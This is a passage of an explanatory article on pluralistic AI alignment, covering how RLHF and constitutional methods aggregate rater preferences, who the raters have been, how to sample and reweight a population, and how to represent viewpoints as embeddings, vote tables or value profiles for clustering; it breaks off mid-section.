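# Representing diverse human values in AI alignment by clustering a population's viewpoints

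## Who judges AI behaviour now, and what is proposed instead

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that effort consists of showing people several answers to the same request, asking which is best, and training the model to produce more answers like it. The judges are mostly paid raters who follow a company's written instructions. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of the field that tries to make models reflect people's disagreements instead of averaging them away. One family of proposals within it is to sample the viewpoints of a whole population, use a computer to group similar ones into clusters, and train a model on a small set of preferences, one for each cluster.

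### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers usually turn people's judgments into a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard method, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The method has three steps. First, raters write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the developers train an existing language model to imitate those answers. Next, the model produces between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, raters rank the answers, and the developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score meant to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place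 of human raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It remains the stage that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

A ranking of nine answers breaks up into 36 pairs, and the reward model learns from the pairs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

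$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by a point, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

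The formula has no term for who is choosing, so all raters share one r. Suppose that 70% of raters always prefer the first answer and 30% always prefer the second. The best fit then scores the first answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked the first answer 70% of the time, so we can't tell from the scores whether raters disagree with each other or are each undecided. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object more generally in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that RLHF assumes models should fit the "average" preference, and so treats human variation as noise.

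The last training step can make this worse. A model that only maximised the score would give the majority's answer every time, so developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for differing from the starting model. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the best policy under the penalty gives the majority's and minority's answers in the ratio (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). This preserves the 70/30 split when β is 1, but produces the majority's answer 99.98% of the time when β is 0.1.

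### Written principles in place of ratings

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces many of the ratings with a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language used to judge and correct a model's responses during training. Developers prompt a model to follow a principle when answering, then train on the contrast between those answers and the ones it gives without the principle. A model can also pick the better of two answers, as a human rater would, so such methods are generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

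Anthropic chose to use a constitution partly because it makes values explicit, whereas ratings only imply them. Its constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included statements that encourage considering non-Western perspectives. But someone has to choose the statements, and a single one can determine the outcome of comparisons that many raters would otherwise have judged. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) audited the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and concluded that in every case the development team had most likely chosen the objectives on its employer's behalf. For three of the six families, the documents gave no information about who had chosen them.

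### Who the raters have been

InstructGPT, described in a 2022 paper, is still among the best-documented commercial cases. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. By Chalkidis's summary, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The hiring test also filtered for outlook. Candidates labelled sensitive material and ranked answers, and OpenAI favoured those who agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Someone with a different sense of what counts as offensive would have been less likely to get the job.

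Even this selected group agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, a single contractor judged most of the comparisons, so the data seldom show where a second would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people and not to "human values" at large. They also found that raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. That is some evidence that the model was not just fitted to the personal tastes of 40 contractors, but it concerns general quality, and they noted that questions on which people disagree needed more study.

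Other early projects were similar. The data for *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's question-answering model with a web browser, came from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half of it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a voluntary survey answered by 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were all based in the United States and 68% were White, though Anthropic did not screen them for agreement because it hoped to get more varied data.

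Later disclosures give less detail about raters. Chalkidis found no information on OpenAI's raters from GPT-4 onwards. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many people made them or their backgrounds. The documents for Claude 4, from May 2025, mention outside platforms that manage data workers, and those for Llama 4 mention vendors and synthetic data. An outsider could not tell from such documents whether a model released in 2025 had 40 raters or 40,000, so the missing figures are not evidence that the pools stayed small.

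Academic datasets are more open and much larger. PRISM drew its participants from 75 countries, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Community Alignment also changed the instructions, asking participants to rank answers by their own opinions and values rather than by an outside standard. A company's rater who follows a rulebook may be recording how well an answer fits the rulebook rather than their own opinion of it, and adding more such raters would not add more viewpoints.

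### Whose opinions the models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of Americans overall and of 60 demographic groups. Their measure accounts for how far apart the options are. If every respondent answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option down scores two thirds, and one that always picks "not at all" scores zero.

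Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Models trained only on internet text were closest to lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, which Santurkar and colleagues connected with the make-up of InstructGPT's rater pool. That pool had almost nobody over 65, and all nine models matched that age group poorly.

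The connection is plausible but loose. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same profile as the untuned models, so human feedback does not by itself produce the liberal shift. The untuned models also represented older people's views poorly, even without feedback from raters. Feedback training does seem to have made answers less varied in at least one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on topics where members of the same party disagree. A shared reward and a weak penalty would be expected to produce this pattern, though Santurkar and colleagues did not test that explanation. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group helped modestly but removed none of the disparities between groups.

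Another 2023 study compared a model's answers with opinion in different countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions and answers from cross-national surveys. The model had gone through constitutional training, but its default answers were still closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Prompting the model to consider a particular country's perspective moved its answers towards opinion in that country, though sometimes by relying on harmful stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of its speakers.

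All of these models are old. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) tests newer ones, small open models from Meta and Alibaba, on a different task, content moderation. It treats each model as another annotator and finds the human annotators it most resembles. With profiles built from three of the datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth, the pattern varied by model. Because the consistent result held across companies and model sizes, the paper attributes it to the labelling tasks or to the text the models first learned from. If that is right, a better rater pool would fix only part of the problem. However, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to the largest systems, and the study compared moderation labels rather than political opinions.

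*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries. The participants' preferences varied substantially more than the responses of various language models.

### The proposed alternative, in six steps

The alternative changes who does the judging and also what happens to the judgments afterwards. Laid end to end, it runs as follows.

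1. Sample people from the population that the model is meant to serve.
2. Elicit their viewpoints. A viewpoint is what a person holds on a question, as shown by the statements they write, their votes on other people's statements, or their choices between a model's responses.
3. Represent the viewpoints as data, either as a table of votes or as embeddings, lists of numbers built so that similar texts or people lie close together.
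4. Cluster the data, so that people or statements that lie close together fall into the same group.
5. Choose a reference preference for each cluster: the statement, principle or reward function that will stand for it in training.
6. Train the model on the reference preferences, with some rule for combining them where they conflict.

This proposal combines the work of different researchers. Community Alignment contributes mainly to the first two steps. Collective Constitutional AI covers the steps from the participants to the written principles of a constitution, which it draws from public deliberation. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) surveys training methods, some of which learn the preferences of groups or individuals, while others, such as MaxMin-RLHF, prioritise the group that the model serves worst.

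Clustering deliberately discards information, and the most obvious reason to accept that loss is to save money. If OpenAI had collected rankings from a thousand people for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, it would have needed 33 million rankings. One ranking per prompt from each of eight groups would have required 264,000. *Who Should We Listen to More?* also treats human feedback as a limited budget shared among different kinds of people, and addresses whose judgments to buy and on which comparisons.

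A short list is also legible. Anyone can read eight principles and object to the third, which nobody can do with a million ratings. (The advantage shrinks when the reference preferences are reward functions, since those are as opaque as any other model.)

A separate model for every person would avoid the compression, but each model would have only one person's judgments to learn from, and questions that concern everyone would remain open. Ouyang and colleagues considered models for separate groups but noted that these might still affect people outside the group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a system can predict one user's preferences accurately without representing the disagreement among many users.

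### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who has several reference preferences must still decide what the model should do with them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three answers, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

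Under Overton pluralism, the model gives one response that sets out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a position as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Once a position is included, the percentage of people who hold it no longer matters. But somebody has to decide which positions fall inside the window, and deciding badly produces false balance.

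Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a perspective on request. If a user asks it to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it might recommend car-free streets with exemptions for disabled drivers, and it would keep to that priority throughout. The model succeeds if it represents the stated perspective faithfully. A broad label such as a nationality can lead it to caricature the group instead, as the experiments with GlobalOpinionQA showed.

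Under distributional pluralism, the probability that the model gives answer y to question x should be close to the share of the population that gives it. Over a thousand separate conversations, the model would favour broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions about 300 times and the present arrangement about 200 times. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest case: if 70% of people hold an opinion, the model produces it 70% of the time. This is useful for trying out a survey on a simulated public. It is stranger in a chatbot, where a person who asks once gets one side of the argument at random, and where a harmful opinion would appear as often as people hold it. It also requires a definite population, and the right one for a general-purpose product is not obvious.

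Clustering errors affect some of the three kinds of model more than others. If the algorithm overlooks a group that makes up 2% of the population, a distributional model gets about two answers in a hundred wrong. An Overton model may omit the group's position every time a relevant question comes up, and a steerable model has no reference preference to use when a member of the group asks for that group's view.

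## Drawing a sample that stands for a population

Before clustering a population's viewpoints, a researcher has to choose the population, the traits on which the sample should match it, the questions to ask, and a way to correct the sample afterwards. Clustering cannot fix errors made at this stage, because the algorithm can only group the answers it is given.

### Users, a country or the world

For a commercial product, the obvious population is its users, who are easy to reach and directly affected by the model's answers. But a sample of users leaves out people whom the model affects indirectly, such as a job applicant whose letter a recruiter summarises with a chatbot. It also leaves out anyone who stopped using the product because its answers suited them badly.

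A country has clearer boundaries, and researchers can check their sample against its census. If they survey several countries, they must decide how much each should count. Suppose they interview 3,000 people in India and 3,000 in France. India has about twenty times as many inhabitants, so pooling the answers gives each French person about twenty times the influence of each Indian person. Weighting by population removes that advantage but reduces France to about 5% of the total. Researchers can't use statistics to settle whether countries or people should count equally.

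Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim of pluralism has to state whose preferences define success, since a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey. In their invented example, a population is split into two equal groups, and option A appeals to 80% of one and 20% of the other. A model that swaps these two figures still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

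### Setting quotas

A quota sets how many people to recruit from a category, such as women aged 25 to 34, and recruitment from that category stops at that number. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes the best-documented attempt to apply quotas to AI feedback worldwide. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people at the end of 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

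For the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could supply samples of at least 300 people that matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. It offered nothing similar for other countries, and its workers outside those two were mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran 33 separate country studies. They used quotas to give each world region a similar number of places and to balance men and women where they could. The full sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. The two census-matched samples also differed somewhat from recent census data.

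Adding more traits soon leaves too few people in each combination. Two genders, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations, so a sample of 300 has an average of six people in each. Adding four levels of education makes 200 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average. Researchers often match each trait separately instead, which can produce the right number of women and of over-65s but hardly any women over 65.

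*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's paper on the Community Alignment dataset, uses two standards for matching samples to a population. For its survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the polling company YouGov matched each national sample on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. For the dataset, Meta hired annotators through a data-labelling platform and collected 233,319 comparisons. Meta's researchers built subsets of this dataset that balance age, gender and ethnicity and include 2,215 people in total. PRISM's creators had used the word "representative" for samples matched at this level, but Meta's researchers used it only for their survey.

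### Choosing the questions

A representative sample reveals little if the response options leave out what some people want. If all four responses to a grieving user are secular, a religious participant who would prefer a religious response has to pick a secular one, and the data won't show that preference.

The Meta survey tested how often this happens. It showed each participant 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Every prompt came with four responses: two that the researchers prepared to express opposite values, one balanced response, and the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the prompts covered two dimensions that political scientists have found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical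 security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices spread widely across both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

This matters for sampling because developers usually generate the candidate answers with such models. When four answers were drawn independently from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival one. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

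They also tried to train models towards each of the four values. With independently drawn answers, the trained models beat the originals little more than half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, they won between 70% and 90% of the time. An AI judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment is evidence that models can learn these values from varied comparisons, but it doesn't show that people were happier with the trained models. Still, recruiting more diverse raters would not have solved the original problem, because the missing answers were not among those the raters could choose from.

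PRISM let participants choose their own topics. It asked each person to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. This lets people raise subjects a researcher would not have thought of, but few people respond to exactly the same prompt. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten annotators judged, which makes disagreement easier to measure.

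### Reweighting the answers

If some groups are still too small after recruitment, the researcher can give their answers more weight. Wu and Bodhwani write the population's answers as a weighted sum over groups that don't overlap and together include everyone:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here P(y | x) is the share of the population giving answer y to question x, P(y | x, g) is the share within group g, and w_g is the group's share of the population.

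Suppose that over-65s make up 20% of a country but only 50 people in a sample of 1,000. Each of them gets a weight of 4, and everyone else a weight of about 0.84. The sample now has the right age balance, at some cost in precision. A common approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{50 \times 4^2 + 950 \times 0.842^2} \approx 680$$

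The weighted sample of 1,000 people is therefore about as informative as an unweighted random sample of 680. It still includes only 50 people over 65, and an unusual opinion among them now counts four times. Weighting could not have corrected the sample if it had included nobody over 65.

### Representative in demographics, or in values

Quotas and weights assume that participants think like the non-participants in their demographic group. This assumption can fail even when a sample matches the census on every trait. In PRISM, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product, and all had chosen to do paid studies online. A retired person who does such studies may view technology differently from one who would never consider it, and weighting by age does not correct for this difference.

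A sample that represents a population's values would contain each viewpoint in the same proportion as the population does. No census of viewpoints exists to check this against, so researchers use demographics instead, which only partly predict people's judgments. In Meta's survey, the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries but varied a great deal within each one. For those prompts, reaching different people in the five countries surveyed would probably have added more new opinions than including a sixth country.

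Alternatively, researchers can start with a sample that social scientists have already drawn. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, base a preference dataset on the Integrated Values Survey, which is nationally representative and asks people directly about their values. But such surveys don't ask about chatbots. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives this as a reason for running a new survey, because it is unclear how a person's general attitudes translate into a preference between two particular responses.

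### How many people hold a rare view

Even a random sample can misrepresent the size of a small minority. If 1% of the population hold a view, a sample of 1,000 will contain 10 of them on average. The standard deviation is √(1000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so in 95% of samples the number will be roughly between 4 and 16. Two researchers using the same method might therefore estimate that 0.4% and 1.6% of people hold the view.

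If 0.1% of a population holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 people will include one of them on average, but has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including none. In a population of 50 million, 50,000 people hold that view. If there are ten such views, the sample will miss between three and four of them on average. Clustering can't recover the missing views, because the algorithm has no data from anyone who holds them.

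A sample of about 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one person with a view held by 0.1% of the population, but one person doesn't make a cluster. Including 30 such people on average would require a sample of 30,000.

Oversampling takes fewer interviews where it works. Suppose half the members of a small religious community hold a view that is almost unknown elsewhere. Interviewing 200 members will yield about 100 people with the view, and the researcher can weight the community's responses down to its true share of the population. But this requires knowing in advance which community to approach. It doesn't help with a view that nobody expected, or one whose few supporters are scattered across every group.

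These figures also assume random sampling, and most AI datasets come from volunteers. If people who hold the 0.1% view are half as likely as others to join an online panel, the chance of missing them all rises from 37% to 61%. Recruiting more people from the same panel would reduce that chance, but the view would still appear at half its true frequency.

### How the choice of raters changes the outcome

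Researchers can use PRISM to test whether any of this affects which model people end up with. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then opened each conversation with a prompt of their own, rated up to four responses from different models on a sliding scale, and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models, with each conversation linked to the participant's profile. Kirk and colleagues used these conversations for three case studies.

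The topics participants discussed varied to some extent with their backgrounds. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But participants from different backgrounds raised many of the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when the question was the same, people differed in which responses they preferred.

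The next study ranked the models and found that, in random groups of 100 participants, chance had a large effect on which of the top ten did best. The ranking also depended on where participants came from and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, and Mistral 7B rose seven among participants from Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones. A developer could change the winner by changing either the sample or the questions.

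In the last study, Kirk and colleagues let one set of people choose a model and measured how well it suited others. Some sets were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched samples. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. Smaller random sets were more likely to choose a model that the population rated lower. In the American sample, men alone made choices that suited the whole population less well than those of a representative set.

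The result for White Americans shows a different problem, which is that average satisfaction can hide a loss to some groups. Models chosen by a hundred White Americans suited the population on average at least as well as those chosen by a hundred representative people, but they left non-White participants worse off.

No choice of panel would have satisfied most people. The model that American participants picked most often won only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others. Participants chose between finished models, so these effects might be larger or smaller when training a new one.

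### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, as it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and later recruited about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). Around a third of these participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

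Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts because reasonable people might disagree about them. Participants didn't comment on the Model Spec itself, but a separate AI model ranked the same responses according to it. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

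The 80% figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had learned from human preferences during training. Its rankings may have matched participants' rankings partly because it predicted what people like, and not because the Model Spec matches their views.

OpenAI's researchers and another AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. Although the exercise gathered varied opinions, it concentrated on preferences common across the group and left disagreement among participants for future research.

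A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), analysed criteria that the same participants had rated or written for judging the responses, such as whether an answer should present both sides. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts with about 17 people per prompt, so the sampling error on a single prompt is that of a sample of 17, not 1,000. If 5% of participants hold a view, a random group of 17 has a 42% chance of including none of them.

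The team published the full set of criteria and a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes a request to explain the Islamic context, which the short version omits. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their pool.

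They tested both versions with 982 raters, including 297 who had not taken part before. Scores from the full version matched the group's average ordering of responses for 75% of pairs, and scores from the short version did so for 76%. This is a good result for predicting the average, but it gives little reassurance about minorities, because their criteria would have had little effect on the average.

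### Simulated respondents

PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to roughly £16,000 for 1,500 people. Language models can answer a questionnaire for almost nothing, and some researchers have proposed using them in place of human participants.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Prompts to Proxies*, don't try to copy real individuals. Their system first gives a language model many invented profiles, with traits such as a political ideology or a tolerance for risk, and keeps adding profiles of the kinds that produce varied answers. A regression then selects a small set of these simulated people, or agents, and weights them so that their combined answers match real survey results:

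$$r_{\text{pop}} \approx \sum_{j} w_j \, f(p_j)$$

Here r_pop is the population's set of answers, f(p_j) is the set of answers from agent j, and the weights w_j add up to one. A penalty in the regression pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the set of agents small. Wang and colleagues tested the agents on questions the regression had not used, from 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's recurring survey. The mean squared error was 0.014, and each survey cost about 80 cents. If the error refers to the share of people choosing each option, the predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points.

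The method needs a real survey to fit, so it can extend a sample but not replace one. It also matches totals, which don't show which opinions go together. If the public splits evenly on two yes-or-no questions, half might say yes to both and half no to both, or half might say yes only to the first and half only to the second. These two populations have identical totals but no clusters in common. Wang and colleagues point out that more than one set of agents can reproduce the same population, so nobody should take the selected agents for its real groups.

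In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested simulated versions of particular people. For each of two tasks, they gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 information about 500 members of a long-running panel of Dutch households. The least detailed personas contained only background facts such as age and household type. The most detailed added a summary of the person's earlier survey answers and the past answers most relevant to the new questions. Each model then predicted each person's answers to later surveys.

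On the panel's regular surveys, a model given no information about the respondents picked the right answer 48% of the time, and the best personas reached 54%. The personas were much better at reproducing the distribution of answers across the population, reducing the error from 0.53 to 0.30 on a measure where zero is a perfect match.

The personas' clusters, however, mostly did not match those of the real respondents. Jia and colleagues clustered each group by its survey answers and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. On the regular surveys, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. Agreement was much higher, around 0.4 to 0.6, in one analysis that clustered men and women separately on one-off surveys, but the improvement did not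 carry over to the regular surveys. The personas' answers to the regular surveys also had less than 70% of the variance of the human answers.

Predictions were worst for people with unusual patterns of answers and for questions on which the public was most divided. A developer would most want a diverse sample in these cases. Accuracy differed little between men and women, age groups or household types, so a check that compared only those groups would have missed the problem. The results come from one Dutch panel and closed questions, so other populations might be easier or harder to simulate.

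## Turning viewpoints into data that can be compared

A clustering algorithm needs a measure of how far apart any two people are. The distance depends on how the researcher represents each person, so two people can be close under one representation and far apart under another. The main representations are embeddings of what people write, tables of their votes, demographic labels, and written descriptions of their values that a language model infers from their past ratings.

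### Embeddings of written statements

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and researchers usually compare two such lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can represent a person by averaging the embeddings of everything that person wrote.

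This lets people answer in their own words and lets the researcher compare people who answered different questions. But two texts can be close because they discuss the same topic, even if their writers disagree about it. "The city should ban cars from the centre" and "The city should never ban cars from the centre" differ by one word. If the model places them close together, the algorithm will produce a cluster of people who care about cars, half of whom may oppose the ban that the other half wants.

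Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They gave three embedding models a claim with an instruction to find arguments that either supported or attacked it, then retrieved the arguments whose embeddings were closest to the request. With the best of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. If each claim had equally many arguments on both sides, a model that recognised topics perfectly but ignored stance would retrieve wrong-side arguments 50% of the time. Deleting the stance word from the request changed its similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

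Training the model on arguments from both sides of each claim cut the error to 2%, but it also led to more retrieved arguments that took the right stance on the wrong claim. On one test set, the share of these arguments rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen, and from 7.5% to 22.6% for another model, Instructor-XL. A more varied training set, which included arguments that a language model had rewritten to take the opposite side, reduced this problem for the stronger models. In these search tests, the request named the stance to look for. A researcher who clusters ordinary statements doesn't name a stance, so an untuned embedding model would probably do no better at that task.

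A text's tone is a poor guide to its stance, since people often argue against one thing by praising another. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), 80% of the texts in favour of something contained more positive than negative words, but only 41% of the texts against something contained more negative than positive words.

Researchers have two ways around the problem. One is to train embeddings to capture stance. *TATA* (2023) does this by pulling together texts that share a label (for, neutral or against) and pushing apart texts that don't. This alone would place a text supporting nuclear power near one supporting school uniforms, so TATA adds a second embedding that tracks the topic. The other is to group texts by topic first and then separate conflicting views. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) does this for company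 reviews, by asking a language model whether the documents under a topic conflict and splitting the topic if they do.

### Tables of votes

If participants vote on statements instead of writing them, stance is explicit. The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, containing 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and a blank where the person didn't vote. Polis, an online consultation tool, collects votes in this form. A simple measure of closeness between persons i and j is their average agreement on the statements they both voted on:

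$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{|S_{ij}|}\sum_{k \in S_{ij}} v_{ik}\,v_{jk}$$

Here v_ik is person i's vote on statement k, and S_ij is the set of statements that both people voted on. The measure is 1 if they always agreed and −1 if they never did.

Missing votes cause most of the difficulty. Suppose a consultation has 500 statements and each person votes on 30 of them, chosen at random. Two people will then have an average of 1.8 statements in common (30 × 30/500). If two people share two statements and vote by tossing a coin, they will match on both a quarter of the time. A researcher can fill in the missing votes with zeros to make everyone comparable, but this moves people who cast few votes towards the middle of the map, where they look like moderates.

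A vote also doesn't record the voter's reason. One person may reject "The city should expand car-free streets" because she wants to keep driving, and another because he wants to ban cars altogether. The table records −1 for both. A second statement could separate them, but only if someone thinks to write it. Because every statement counts equally, ten statements about parking and one about schools will produce clusters that mostly reflect views on parking.

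Still, approval and disapproval can reveal opposing groups without any analysis of what people wrote. *Learning Stance Embeddings from Signed Social Graphs* (2022) turned positive and negative interactions between users of Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, into a list of numbers for each user. When plotted, the users formed two distinct clusters. (The plot squeezed many dimensions into two by a method that can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so it is better evidence that there were two camps than of how far apart they were.)

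### Demographic labels

Demographic data are easier to collect than statements or votes. Two people are close if they give the same demographic answers, but this representation discards every other difference between them. Two 70-year-old women from the same town and ethnic group become the same point even if they have never voted for the same party.

How much this matters depends on how well the labels predict what people think. Researchers can measure that by comparing the labels with other ways of representing the same people.

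### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison and introduced a new representation, the value profile. A value profile lists, in ordinary language, the values that might explain a person's ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language and a belief that intent matters more than impact.

The system uses two language models. The first, the encoder, reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes the profile. Its prompt calls for an exhaustive list of general values or beliefs and allows speculation. The second, the decoder, reads the profile and a new question, then gives a probability for each answer the rater might choose. In one example, the decoder predicted whether a rater would consider it moral to refuse a vaccine. It gave a 94% probability to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good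 above individual needs, and 92% to "moral" when the profile emphasised individual liberty.

Two profiles are therefore close if they lead to similar predictions, whether or not they use similar words. This avoids the main problem with embeddings, because profiles that discuss the same issue from opposite sides lead to different predictions. Raters also do not need to have judged the same items, which comparing votes requires.

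But a profile is a guess about a person's values. Someone who marks a crude joke about nuns as toxic might be devout, or might dislike jokes about any group of women. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that if the ratings fit both explanations, the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Profiles also can't capture values that people find hard to put into words. All the profiles were in English, and the raters never saw theirs. The researchers suggest letting people correct their profiles or write their own.

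### How much each representation reveals

To compare representations, Sorensen and colleagues asked how much each one helps a model predict ratings it hasn't seen. They used six datasets.

| Dataset | What was rated | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one survey wave) | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a comment is hateful or toxic | 864 | 37,000 |
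| DICES | Whether a chatbot conversation is toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 (values, not people) | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion statements | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |

For each dataset they trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They did this several times, giving it either no information about the rater, demographic labels, a value profile, or examples of the rater's own past ratings. They scored predictions by log loss, which is −ln p when the model gave probability p to the answer the rater actually chose. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The usable information in a representation R is the amount by which it lowers the average loss on held-out ratings:

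$$I(R \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

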